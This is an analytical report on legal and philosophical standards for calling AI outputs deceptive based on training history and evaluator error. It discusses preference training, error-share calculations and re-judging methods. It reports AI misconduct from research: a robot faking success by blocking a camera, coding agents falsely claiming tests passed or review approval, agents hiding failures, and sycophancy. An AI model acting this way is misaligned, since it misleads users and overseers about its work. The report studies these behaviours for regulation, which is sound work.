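# How much evaluator error makes an AI output deceptive? Standards for tests based on training history

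## Why a test based on training rewards can condemn almost every output

Deception ordinarily involves an intention to mislead. There is no settled way to tell whether an AI system has intentions, so some definitions of AI deception look instead at how training produced the system's behavior. Under these definitions, an output is deceptive if training rewarded it because it misled the people or models that judged it. But these judges often make mistakes, and if one mistaken reward is enough to make an output deceptive, nearly everything a modern language model writes will count as deceptive.

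### How preference training works

A freshly built language model, called a base model, only continues text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces George W. Bush's name, followed by dates and scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has gone through further training, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. That further training included worked examples to imitate and *preference training*, which trains a model to produce outputs that evaluators prefer.

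Suppose a user asks a coding assistant why a program crashes. The model writes two answers. An evaluator reads both and picks the one that seems better, and the developer stores the question together with the chosen answer and the rejected one. After collecting many such pairs the developer fits a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, a score. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores until they predict the evaluators' choices as well as they can, under the formula

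P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that evaluators will pick each one half the time. If answer A leads by one point, it predicts that they will pick A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by three points, about 95%.

Next, the developer trains the assistant itself. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Reinforcement* here means that adjustment. The developer repeats this cycle many times. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and adjust the assistant directly on the stored pairs, but they depend just as heavily on the evaluators' choices.

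An evaluator in this sense can be a person or another model. Models are much cheaper, which pushes developers towards them. Lambert puts a single human judgement at roughly a dollar or more in 2026, and a judgement by an AI model at under a cent. He adds that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest systems is unknown.

Training uses very little of an evaluator's judgement. In Anthropic's early work, people marked their preference between two answers on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced each mark to a record of which answer won before they fitted the reward model. That record leaves out the evaluator's reasons. If one evaluator picks an explanation because she has checked that it is correct, and another picks the same explanation because it sounds confident and he assumes it is correct, the two choices have the same effect on the fit.

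### The test, and why a drafter would want it

Under the selection-history test, an output is deceptive if training reinforced that kind of output because it misled evaluators. A single answer to a single user has no training history of its own, so someone has to assign the answer to a *behaviour type*, a class of similar outputs, and examine the history of that class.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a proposal for defining the Act's terms on manipulation, describes a robot trained with human feedback to pick up a ball. It learned instead to place its hand where it blocked the camera's view of the ball, which created a false impression of success. The test clearly counts this movement as deceptive, and nobody has to decide what the robot wanted. The evaluators wrongly believed that the hand had the ball, and the reward they gave because of that belief made the movement more likely.

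The same proposal recommends defining deception as an intentional act that aims to distort a user's understanding, preferences or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. An enforcement agency using that definition would have to prove intention, and it is far from clear what would count as proof. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) leaves intent out of its definition because ascribing intent to existing AI systems is difficult and may stay difficult for future ones. The paper also points to an advantage that AI developers have over biologists studying deceptive signals in animals. Developers chose the training objective and can measure it, whereas biologists have to infer from evolutionary fitness whether a signal benefited the animal that sent it.

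A test based on training rewards therefore gives the drafter of a prohibition a question that inspectors can investigate through documents. A developer may hold the pairs of answers, the evaluators' choices, the instructions they worked under and the reward model's scores, and an inspector with access can examine all of them. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so hardly anyone can see these records except the developer and any authority with the power to demand them.

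### How a small error rate reaches nearly everything

In this report, a reward is *mistaken* if the evaluator gave it because of a false belief about the output or its subject. Rewarding a wrong answer is not always a mistake in this sense, because an evaluator may knowingly pick the less bad of two wrong answers. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer in preference data is often better than its rival without being correct. A bias need not involve a mistake either. An evaluator may prefer long answers simply because he likes them, though one who takes length as a sign of careful research may well hold a false belief.

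The strictest way to apply the test is the *any-contribution standard*, under which an output is deceptive if mistaken reward contributed anything to its reinforcement. It has a certain literal logic, since if the evaluators' false beliefs did some of the work, the behaviour is there partly because it misled them. Now suppose that 5% of judgements are mistaken (a round figure for illustration; measured rates vary a good deal with the task) and that training rewarded some behaviour 100 times, with each judgement independent of the others. The chance that all 100 rewards were sound is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6%. The chance that at least one was mistaken is therefore

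1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Fourteen rewards raise the chance above one half. More accurate evaluators help less than one might hope, because training can reward a common behaviour far more than 100 times.

| Share of judgements that are mistaken | 100 rewards | 1,000 rewards | 10,000 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 63.4% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.99% |

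*Chance that at least one reward was mistaken, if judgements are independent.*

To keep the chance below 5% across a mere 100 rewards, evaluators could afford no more than about one mistake in 1,950 judgements.

The independence assumption is not quite true, because mistakes cluster. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgements are consistent but biased, and a consistent evaluator with a blind spot will make the same mistake wherever the blind spot applies. If the 100 judgements come in ten batches of ten, and each batch is either wholly sound or wholly mistaken, the chance of at least one mistaken reward drops to about 40%. But with 1,000 rewards in a hundred such batches, the chance is back at 99.4%, so clustering only increases the number of rewards needed before a mistake is almost certain.

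Finding a mistaken reward in a behaviour's training history is weak evidence of deception if almost every behaviour has one. Suppose an inspector thinks a behaviour is equally likely to be innocent or deceptive. She has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one mistaken reward in its history if it is innocent and, we assume, a 100% chance if it is deceptive. If she finds one, her estimate that the behaviour is deceptive should rise only from 50% to about 50.15%.

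The same problem affects a distinction that Kenton and colleagues rely on. They separate deception from error by asking whether the system benefits, and they suggest interpreting "benefit" as lower loss or higher reward. An untrue statement that brings the system no benefit is an error. But evaluators sometimes miss an error and reward it, and that reward counts as a benefit. If one such reward is enough to make a statement deceptive, then whether it counts as error or deception depends on whether an evaluator noticed it was untrue.

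### A correct explanation and a false report

In one output, the coding assistant fluently and correctly explains why the program crashed. In another, it reports that it ran the test suite and every test passed, though it ran no tests.

The correct explanation belongs to a type of behaviour that evaluators have rewarded many times: fluent explanations of technical faults. Most of those explanations were right, but a few, say five in a hundred, were wrong, and evaluators believed them because they read well. If the evaluators had recognised those five errors, they would still have rewarded the other ninety-five, and with good reason.

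The false report has a different training history. An evaluator who sees the final message but no log of what the assistant ran prefers "all tests pass" to "I could not run the tests" because she believes the claim. Some rewards for such reports may have been sound, for example where the evaluator had checked the code herself and liked it regardless of the claim. But suppose that ninety in a hundred depended on the false belief. A *corrected evaluator*, a hypothetical one with the same aims but without that belief, would have rejected the report in most of those cases.

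Researchers have documented this behaviour. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, describe agents that meet an obstacle, conceal their failure and take actions nobody requested without reporting them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them, and its examples of severe misbehaviour include false claims that a review agent had given its approval. These findings don't establish whether evaluators' mistakes taught the agents to behave this way. The selection-history test requires an inspector to look for that answer in the training records.

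Both of the assistant's outputs have mistaken rewards in their history, so both count as deceptive under the any-contribution standard, though hardly anyone would call the correct explanation deceptive. The two outputs differ in how much of their reinforcement came from mistakes, but the standard doesn't depend on that amount.

### Over-inclusive rules and red lines

Lawyers call a rule *over-inclusive* when it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover. A speed limit is mildly over-inclusive because it applies even to a careful driver on an empty road. Legislators accept this because the limit still separates most dangerous driving from most safe driving, and because the penalty is a fine.

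A rule can be broad without being over-inclusive. In *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) count sycophancy (putting a user's approval ahead of accuracy) as deception, along with polished, authoritative prose that conceals misinformation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes an earlier survey by Park and colleagues, whose definition also includes sycophancy, but limits its own case study to the deception of AI evaluators. Including sycophancy is debatable, but there is a reason to do so, because it leaves the user with a false belief. The any-contribution standard also covers the correct explanation, even though the belief it gives the user is true. Chen and colleagues stop well short of that standard. They class invented references that happen to look insightful and earn good feedback as errors, unless the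 pattern recurs consistently and influences what people believe and do.

Over-inclusiveness does the most damage in a *red line*, a prohibition on an AI behaviour or use that the parties agree must never be crossed. A regulator can use discretion in enforcing a speed limit, but not in enforcing an absolute prohibition. If the red line forbids deceptive outputs and the any-contribution standard defines them, every preference-trained model breaches it on the day the agreement takes effect. The parties can withdraw all of those models, or they can ignore the text and proceed against whichever developer they already had in mind. The standard also gives developers bad incentives. A developer that cuts its evaluators' error rate from 5% to 1% remains in breach, while one that never rechecks a judgement has no recorded mistakes for an inspector to find.

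A drafter who wants to keep the test therefore has to make it depend on the amount of mistaken reward. Under a *proportional standard*, deceptiveness, or the penalty for it, rises with the *error share*, the fraction of a behaviour type's reinforcement that comes from mistaken reward. Under a *threshold standard*, an output is deceptive once the error share exceeds a fixed level. Under a *but-for standard*, an output is deceptive only if training would not have reinforced the behaviour without the mistaken rewards.

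## Stating the test and choosing what it applies to

If the test has to depend on the amount of mistaken reward, the definitions it comes from are the obvious place to look for an amount. Most of these definitions come from biology. Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the mating flashes of another kind of firefly and eat the males that respond. Biologists wanted to call this deception without supposing that a firefly intends anything, so they defined deception by what a signal does and why it exists.

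### Three definitions

The biologists Searcy and Nowicki published an influential definition in 2005, and Kenton and colleagues adapted it for AI. On their version a signal Y is deceptive if:

1. a receiver registers Y from a signaller;
2. the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant that X was the case; and
3. X is not the case.

In the coding assistant's false report, Y is the message that every test passed. The evaluator approves the work, which would be appropriate if the tests had passed, and her approval raises the assistant's reward. Kenton and colleagues made one change to the biologists' wording so that withholding a signal can also count as deception. Searcy and Nowicki had left this out because the animals they studied were mostly rivals, whereas people want AI systems to be cooperative. An assistant that skips the tests and doesn't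 mention it can therefore meet the definition too.

This definition fits training better than it fits use. When a user later believes the same false report, the assistant usually earns no reward, because training is over. Calling the later output deceptive therefore requires checking whether such reports earned reward from the evaluators they misled. This leads to the selection-history test, which raises a difficulty that doesn't arise when judging a single response. A history contains thousands of responses, and only some of them will meet the three conditions.

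Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, make history part of the definition of deception. They rely on a theory in which a trait's function is the effect that explains why natural selection favoured it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so only the pumping is a function. On their account, something is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation and it does cause it. The signaller doesn't have to benefit, so deception can include white lies that leave the liar worse off.

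One of Artiga and Paternotte's examples is the tufted capuchin monkey. Low-ranking capuchins give false predator alarms to draw dominant monkeys away from food. A capuchin that wrongly believes a predator is near also gives an alarm, and misleads the group just as much. Artiga and Paternotte call the mistaken alarm an error, because alarm calls exist in the population as a result of having carried true information about predators "often enough", though they don't say how often that is.

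The survey *AI Deception* offers a more formal version. A system sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the action brings the system an actual or potential gain, if the action is rational given the belief, and if the belief differs from what the system believes. Including potential gains makes the first condition very broad. The last condition also requires someone to establish what the system believes, a difficulty that definitions of this kind were meant to avoid.

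To distinguish deception from an isolated invented reference, the survey requires a pattern that recurs, influences people and strengthens over time. The signal must also become more likely as it becomes more useful to the system. An experimenter can check the influence by intervening. These are sensible things to measure, and an inspector could look for some of them without training records. But the survey doesn't specify how often a pattern must recur, so a model that invents a reference in one answer out of twenty could count as showing either a recurring pattern or a rare lapse.

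So none of the three definitions specifies how much of the selection must be due to misleading. But unlike the bare selection-history test, each requires something to go wrong in the receiver's beliefs on that particular occasion. The assistant's correct explanation of the crash gives the user a true belief, so it ordinarily wouldn't count as deceptive under any of them, whatever mistakes its training history contains.

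A drafter should probably copy that requirement, but under the any-contribution standard, almost every plausible mistake would still count as deceptive. If the assistant explains another crash just as fluently and gets it wrong, the output misleads the user, and the few wrong explanations that evaluators rewarded in training are enough to make it deceptive.

### Whether a little selection is enough

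Philosophers of biology have debated how much selection a trait needs in order to have a function, though they were discussing functions in general and not deception. Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, answers an objection based on the fact that natural selection comes in degrees. Selection has favoured nostril hairs, which keep out airborne particles. Selection for the channels that carry chloride ions across cell membranes, whose failure causes cystic fibrosis, has been far stronger. Yet people ordinarily speak of a trait as either having a function or not. If functions come from selection, the theorist apparently needs either a cut-off or a notion of partial function. The critic doubts that biology supplies a principled cut-off, and a cut-off chosen for convenience would make functions depend on human interests.

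Kingsbury replies that there is one principled place to draw the line, at zero, so any degree of selection gives a trait a full function. She argues that nobody ever supposed that the several functions of a single trait had mattered equally to selection. Explanations routinely leave out minor causes, but those causes are still real. She admits that it is hard to rule out that the heart's noise once helped some ancestor very slightly, in which case making that noise may be one of the heart's functions. Her examples go some way towards showing that some effects would still count as accidents, but she accepts that showing the line falls in the right place would take much more work.

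This is the any-contribution standard applied to biology, where it may be tolerable because a biologist can leave a trivial function unmentioned without consequence. In a prohibition, each trivial function would be a breach. Kingsbury thinks it unlikely that anyone would use such tiny contributions to justify claims of biological dysfunction, but someone drafting a prohibition can't count on a developer's competitors to show the same restraint.

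The drafter can also use a conventional cut-off, which Kingsbury can't do because she needs functions to exist independently of what anyone cares about. Legislators often draw conventional lines. They owe the public a good reason for putting a line at one level and not another, but that reason can come from the purpose of the rule.

In the limiting case Kingsbury describes, a trait gains a function because an ancestor that had it outreproduced competitors that didn't. Holding up spectacles is not a function of noses, because it never helped people with noses outreproduce people without them. Preference training also works by comparison. If both answers claim that the tests passed, the evaluator's false belief in that claim does not explain why she picked one of them. The formula used to fit the reward model depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so anything that adds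 the same amount to both cancels out. An inspector who counted every chosen answer containing a false claim would therefore overstate the error share, which should include only mistakes that helped one answer beat another.

### What counts as misleading

A loose definition of "misleading" also inflates the error share, because sound rewards then count as mistaken. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, finds this looseness in Searcy and Nowicki's second condition, which requires only that the response would be appropriate *if* the signal meant X. One can imagine a false X to fit nearly any response. For example, fleeing in response to an animal's alarm call would be appropriate if the call meant that a vehicle full of poachers was coming, but the absence of poachers hardly makes the call deceptive.

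Kenton and colleagues kept this wording, so their version has the same weakness. When an evaluator rewards a correct explanation of a crash, her response would also be appropriate if the explanation meant "I reproduced this fault on a second machine", which the assistant did not do. Read literally, the definition therefore counts a true and useful explanation as deceptive, which defeats the safeguard described above. To fix this, the test should consider only what the output actually conveyed to the evaluator, and ignore other meanings that would also make sense of her response.

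Measuring misinformation by probabilities can make a test too loose in a different way. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state of affairs or raises the probability of a false one. Suppose a crash has four equally likely causes and the assistant correctly reports that it must be one of two. The probability of the true cause rises from 25% to 50%, but so does the probability of the other remaining candidate, which is false. By Skyrms's measure, this helpful answer misinforms. Skyrms didn't call all such signals deceptive, and added conditions about who benefits and who loses. Birch objects to definitions that include useful but ambiguous information. A test that included it would classify as deceptive every honest answer that narrows a question without settling it.

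Birch and, separately, Fallis and Lewis pressed this point against the functional account, which had left "misinformation" undefined. Artiga and Paternotte reply in *Deception as Mimicry* (2023) that the receiver must end up in a state with false content. Hiding part of the truth isn't enough. Monarch and viceroy butterflies, for example, look alike and both taste bad. A predator can't tell which one it sees, but the resemblance doesn't have the function of giving the predator a false belief.

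The reply deals with the ambiguous answer about the crash and also narrows when silence counts as deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte now count a trait as deceptive if it produces or maintains a false state in the receiver, but not if it only prevents the receiver from learning something true. An assistant that says nothing about tests it didn't run maintains a false belief if the user already thinks it ran them, but only leaves the user uninformed if the user has never thought about tests. Kenton and colleagues' clause on withheld signals might cover both cases. Artiga and Paternotte remark that a similar borderline case in animal camouflage doesn't seem to matter much, but the distinction would matter a great deal to a developer whose product leaves things out of its reports.

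Birch's own definition is stricter in another way, because it requires the sender to exploit the receiver by drawing out behaviour that is beneficial in a different kind of situation, and that the receiver shows only because the signal makes that situation seem more likely. This separates the two familiar outputs fairly well. The evaluator approves the unfinished code only because the report makes it seem likely that the tests passed, whereas she would have approved the correct explanation without any false belief. But the definition applies to one signal at a time, so it doesn't settle what an inspector should conclude about a model that has learned from thousands of rewards, a fraction of which were exploitative in this sense.

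### The same output under four descriptions

To calculate that fraction, the inspector first has to decide which rewards to include. A new output's history is the history of its behaviour type, but every output belongs to many types.

Suppose a model confidently tells a user to take twice the safe dose of a medicine. The output is a confident answer, a confident medical answer, a confident dosage and a confident false dosage. The figures below are invented and assume that every reward had the same effect on the model.

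| Behaviour type | Rewards in training | Mistaken rewards | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
| Confident medical answer | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Confident dosage | 200 | 38 | 19% |
| Confident false dosage | 40 | 38 | 95% |

*Each type is part of the one above it, so the 38 mistaken rewards for false dosages appear in every row.*

The output and its training are the same in every row. With a 50% limit, the model would pass under three descriptions and fail under the fourth.

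In *Internal perspectivalism*, Winning (2020) calls this a generality problem, a term he borrows from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers in that field hold that a belief is justified if a reliable type of process produced it. Someone who recognises a friend through a window, under a street lamp on a foggy night, has used eyesight at night, eyesight under a street lamp and eyesight in fog, which are not equally reliable. We have to choose one of these types before we can use the theory to decide whether the belief is justified.

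Winning shows that theories of function based on selection have the same problem. Mice might evolve hearing that picks up the frequencies hawks make, and a mutation might then produce hawks that are almost silent at those frequencies. When the mice fail to hear one of these hawks, their hearing is malfunctioning if selection favoured it for detecting hawks, but working perfectly if selection favoured it for detecting noise at those frequencies. Both descriptions fit the evolutionary history equally well, so a more complete record wouldn't settle which is right. Complete training records wouldn't settle the question for the dosage either.

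### What could justify a classification

The 95% in the bottom row has little to do with medicine. Evaluators who reward a false statement have usually failed to notice that it is false, so almost any type described as false or wrong will have a high error share, including "fluent but wrong explanation of a crash." Classifying outputs by whether they are true brings back the result that nearly every plausible mistake is deceptive, so the narrowest type may be less fair than its close resemblance to the output suggests.

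A description that leaves out truth altogether causes the opposite problem. Suppose evaluators rewarded 100 false reports that tests passed, 90 of them by mistake, and 900 true reports for good reasons. The error share for "reports that the tests passed" is then 90 in 1,000, or 9%, because the true reports dilute the false ones, which are the clearest case of deception in this discussion.

Winning's own solution suggests a middle course between these results. He argues that a system can determine the right level of description by consistently responding to some differences and ignoring others, even if it has no mind. For a language model, this would mean defining behaviour types by differences that the model can detect when it writes the output. A coding assistant normally has a record of the commands it has run, so it can behave one way when the record contains a test run and another way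 when it doesn't. Training can reinforce the two behaviours separately. "Reports success with no test run on record" is then a legitimate type, with an error share of about 90%. An inspector can check whether the model responds to the difference by editing the record and seeing whether the report changes.

The dosage case is harder. If nothing available to the model distinguishes right doses from wrong ones, training can't have reinforced wrong doses as such, only stating doses confidently, and the error share is 19%. If the same model gives the safe dose when a user phrases the question differently, that could justify a narrower type, such as confident doses that contradict the model's other answers. Considering how the model's answers vary comes close to the conditions about motive or mechanism that some drafters would add to the test, but here it serves only to decide which rewards to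 group together.

A developer could exploit this criterion by hiding a model's record of commands from it. The model then couldn't distinguish reports backed by a test run from those that aren't, so its false reports would fall into the broad type and its error share would drop. To prevent this, the drafter would have to treat hiding the record as a violation itself, or define the type by what a properly equipped model could have detected.

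The purpose of a rule can also justify a classification. If a rule is meant to protect patients, there is reason to examine medical answers separately from restaurant recommendations, even if the model produces both in the same way. A legislature is supposed to have interests, so Winning's objection to theories that let an observer's interests determine biological functions does not apply to it. The danger is in choosing the type after seeing the case. In the debate about knowledge, critics complained that a philosopher could start with the verdict that seemed right and then look for a type of process that delivered it. An inspector could likewise start with a verdict and pick a type from the table above to support it.

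The definition of a behaviour type should include dates as well as a description. Suppose lay evaluators gave 800 rewards for confident tax advice, 25% of them mistaken, and the developer then hired accountants, who gave another 200, 2% of them mistaken. The error share is 20.4% over the whole history but 2% over the latest round. Artiga and Paternotte favour a theory that ties functions to the recent past, while conceding that no principle determines how recent. Kingsbury would keep the older functions, so that a dark moth's colouring is still for camouflage after the soot has gone and the trees are pale again. For a trained model, the choice of period should probably depend on whether the later rewards changed the behaviour or merely came after it.

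### Who should choose

A developer accused of deception will favour the type "confident answer", with its error share of 4%, while an authority that wants a conviction will favour "confident false dosage". Either can get the result it wants without lying about the records, so neither should choose the type once the error shares are known.

The authority could publish its list of types in advance, stating the feature that defines each one and the period of training it covers. Developers could contest an entry by showing that their models can't detect the feature. Developers would know from the list what they had to monitor, but it would miss behaviours that nobody had foreseen. For those, a separate panel could classify the output after seeing the conversation and the information the model had, but before anyone calculated an error share. Its members might still disagree about how narrow the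 type should be, but they wouldn't know which answer would lead to the developer's conviction.

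## Finding the mistaken rewards and how common they are

Once someone has settled on the type of behaviour, an inspector has to decide which of the rewards for it were mistaken. Preference records usually leave out the evaluators' reasons, so the inspector needs another way to find out why each answer won.

### Sorting rewards into four groups

A reward is *deserved* if the evaluator had good reason to prefer the answer under her instructions. It is a matter of *taste* if she preferred the answer for a quality she likes and knows that was why. It is *noise* if the choice was an accident, such as a misplaced click or a guess made when tired. It is *mistaken* if her choice rested on a false belief.

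With the evaluator's help, an inspector could sort a reward in four steps:

1. Show her the same two answers again some weeks later, several times and in varying order. If she picks each about equally often, or keeps picking the other one without having learned anything new, treat the original reward as noise.
2. If her choice is stable, ask what she believed about the answers and check whether it was true.
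3. If she believed something false, tell her the truth and let her choose again. If she changes her mind, the reward was mistaken.
4. If she sticks to her choice, or believed nothing false, compare her reason with her instructions. The reward is deserved if the instructions support that reason, and a matter of taste if she was following her own liking.

Telling the evaluator the truth is an attempt to turn her into the corrected evaluator. It also deals with mixed motives, such as when she enjoys fluent prose and also trusts it a little too much. The inspector doesn't have to weigh the two motives, only to check whether she makes the same choice once she knows the truth.

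The same quality in an answer can earn a reward of any kind.

| Quality | Deserved | Taste | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Clear wording helps the user apply a correct fix | She enjoys polished prose and knows it adds nothing | The polish convinces her that a wrong fix is right |
| Confidence | The evidence is strong and the user needs a firm answer | She finds hedging tiresome | She assumes a firm tone means the assistant checked |
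| Flattery | The user's work is good and the praise is accurate | She enjoys a compliment she knows to be empty | She takes empty praise for an honest assessment |
| Length | The extra detail answers the question | She likes long answers | She takes padding for research |

*Noise has no column because it doesn't depend on the quality of the answer.*

Noise from accidental choices matters less than its frequency suggests. These choices favour each answer about equally, so they make the reward model's scores less precise without pushing the assistant in any particular direction. Mistakes can change the assistant's behaviour systematically, because they push it in a consistent direction whenever the same quality in an answer keeps giving evaluators the same false belief.

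Flattery is the hardest quality to classify, because in some datasets the evaluator is also the user. If he states a false opinion and prefers the answer that agrees with it, the reward is mistaken, because he gave it on the basis of a false belief about the answer's subject and the truth might have changed his choice. One could argue that the answer didn't mislead him, since he was already wrong, but Artiga and Paternotte's revised account covers maintaining a false state as well as producing one, which supports counting the reward as mistaken. The reward is a matter of taste only if he would want the agreement even after learning that he was wrong.

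### Why a measured bias is not an error rate

Researchers have mostly measured biases, meaning how often evaluators choose answers with a given feature. Suppose evaluators choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time. That figure doesn't show how much of the ten-point excess over an even split comes from longer answers being better, from evaluators' taste, or from their mistakes.

The ten points don't set an upper limit on mistakes either, because evaluators' opposite tendencies can cancel out. If half the evaluators believe every confident answer and the other half distrust every one, confident answers will win half the time. The evaluators will look perfectly neutral as a group, though many of their choices rest on a false belief.

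To get from a bias to an error rate, someone has to establish which answers were right and whether the evaluators knew it.

### Re-judging and its own errors

The original evaluators have usually left, and those who can still be found may not remember their reasons. An inspector can instead ask better-informed people to re-judge a sample of the old pairs of answers. These could be experts, or ordinary evaluators with more time and a reference answer. They should follow the original instructions, since the corrected evaluator has the same aims as the real one. They also need to see both answers, because the original evaluator may have knowingly picked the less bad of two wrong ones.

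Another way to inform evaluators is to show them the consequences of the assistant's advice. *RLHS* (2025) presents a training method in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. For example, a shopper would rate a recommendation after learning how the product turned out. The method was designed to produce better rewards, but an inspector could also use simulated outcomes to re-examine old ones. The outcomes have to be believable, though, and *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture complex, multi-stage situations.

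Re-judges make mistakes too. Suppose they catch 80% of mistaken rewards, wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, and flag 12% of the sample overall. If *t* is the true rate of mistakes, then

0.12 = 0.80 × *t* + 0.05 × (1 − *t*)

so *t* = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

In a sample of 1,000 rewards, this means about 93 were mistaken and 907 were sound. The re-judges catch 75 of the mistaken ones but also wrongly flag 45 of the sound ones, so more than a third of their 120 flags are wrong. The corrected rate may be good enough for estimating the share of rewards that were mistaken, but the flags don't reliably show which ones were.

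The estimate also depends heavily on how often re-judges wrongly flag sound rewards. If they flag 10% of them instead of 5%, the same 12% implies a true rate of only 2.9%, while a false-alarm rate of 2% implies 12.8%. Even if the inspector knows the re-judges' accuracy exactly, chance leaves a 95% range of about 6.6% to 12.0% for a sample of 1,000 at the 5% false-alarm rate.

To learn how accurate the re-judges are, the inspector can mix in cases with a known answer, such as explanations containing a planted error. But planted errors may be easier to spot than errors that have already fooled one evaluator. If so, the re-judges' real catch rate is below 80% and the corrected rate is too low. The problem is worst when re-judges miss the same kinds of mistakes as the original evaluators, because then nobody flags them.

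Using an AI model as re-judge is cheaper, but its accuracy needs the same scrutiny. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a grader that decides whether an answer agreed with a claim it should have challenged. The grader matched the human majority on 275 of 299 examples, or 92%. This agreement rate doesn't show how many mistakes the grader misses. If only 8% of a sample were mistaken, a grader that never flagged anything would also score 92%.

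People may not agree on the right answer. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked people to label misleading rhetoric, such as vague qualifiers and literally true statements that give a false impression. Agreement among the labelers ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. An inspector can correct for re-judges who are sometimes wrong, but not for a category they can't apply consistently.

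### What evaluators prefer

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five qualities: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each quality, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate that quality while leaving the rest alone. Since any rewriting changes an answer slightly, they rewrote the exaggerated version back into a plain one and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority view as the human preference. The researchers gave such pairs to four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

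The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. They disagreed least about lists, which both people and reward models favored. The commercial models chose the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

These results concern preferences. The experiment tried to change the style of an answer while keeping its content, so someone could prefer the version with a numbered list without believing anything false. The people who picked sycophantic answers half the time may have been misled often or hardly at all. Someone who disagrees with the majority isn't necessarily wrong either, since three people can share a false impression.

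The experiment also raises the question of what it means for a model to be mistaken. A language model acting as judge can output a verdict on whether an answer is correct, so an inspector can supply the truth and see whether the model's preference changes, much as with a person. Because a reward model returns only a score, it seems better to treat the people whose choices it learned from as the evaluators, and to treat any exaggeration of their leanings as a separate effect of training.

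Bharadwaj and colleagues found signs of such exaggeration. In 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data, evaluators chose the answer with lists 65.5% of the time when only one answer had them, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. On the rewritten pairs, the five qualities had a weak negative correlation with human choices (−0.12 on average) and a moderate positive one with a reward model's choices (+0.36). The reward models had apparently amplified slight tendencies in the data, though these tendencies were preferences rather than known false beliefs.

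It is also hard to correct evenly. When the researchers trained the reward models on extra examples that penalised these qualities, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But disagreement on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original models already favoured it slightly less than people did.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find recurring differences between the two answers in a pair, rather than choosing the qualities in advance. They had a language model describe each difference in words, then estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning across seven datasets, holding length constant.

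Headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic collected. But evaluators don't always reward confidence. Asserting a definite opinion instead of staying neutral lowered the win rate by 8 points in PRISM, a dataset whose participants often discussed contentious subjects such as abortion.

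The votes against refusals show that a reward can be bad without being mistaken. Many of those voters chose toxic content over a proper refusal. They could read what they were choosing, so most of these rewards probably reflect the voters' taste, even though the developer doesn't want them. A ban on deception isn't the right way to remove them.

Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might outweigh other features in evaluators' choices. Their results therefore show which features evaluators prefer, but little about evaluators' mistakes. The closest example to a false report is a chatbot claiming it can generate images when the rival answer admits it can't. Answers making this claim did about 3 points worse on Chatbot Arena, so the claim doesn't seem to have fooled voters overall, though an average would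 hide any voters it did fool.

In their work, some annotators had also written down why they chose an answer. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one difference the method had found in that pair, compared with 33% for differences picked at random from those absent from the pair. This suggests that written reasons would help an inspector, but they are too brief and unreliable to settle a case alone.

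### Agreeing with users who are right and users who are wrong

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that, other things being equal, evaluators favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. They described pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer evaluators had chosen. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

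Later papers often cited such results to explain why chatbots flatter people. But a user's beliefs may well be true, and a reward for agreeing with a true belief is usually deserved. To separate the cases, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a grader on 41,783 examples in which a user had made a claim. The grader recorded whether the claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the claim and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

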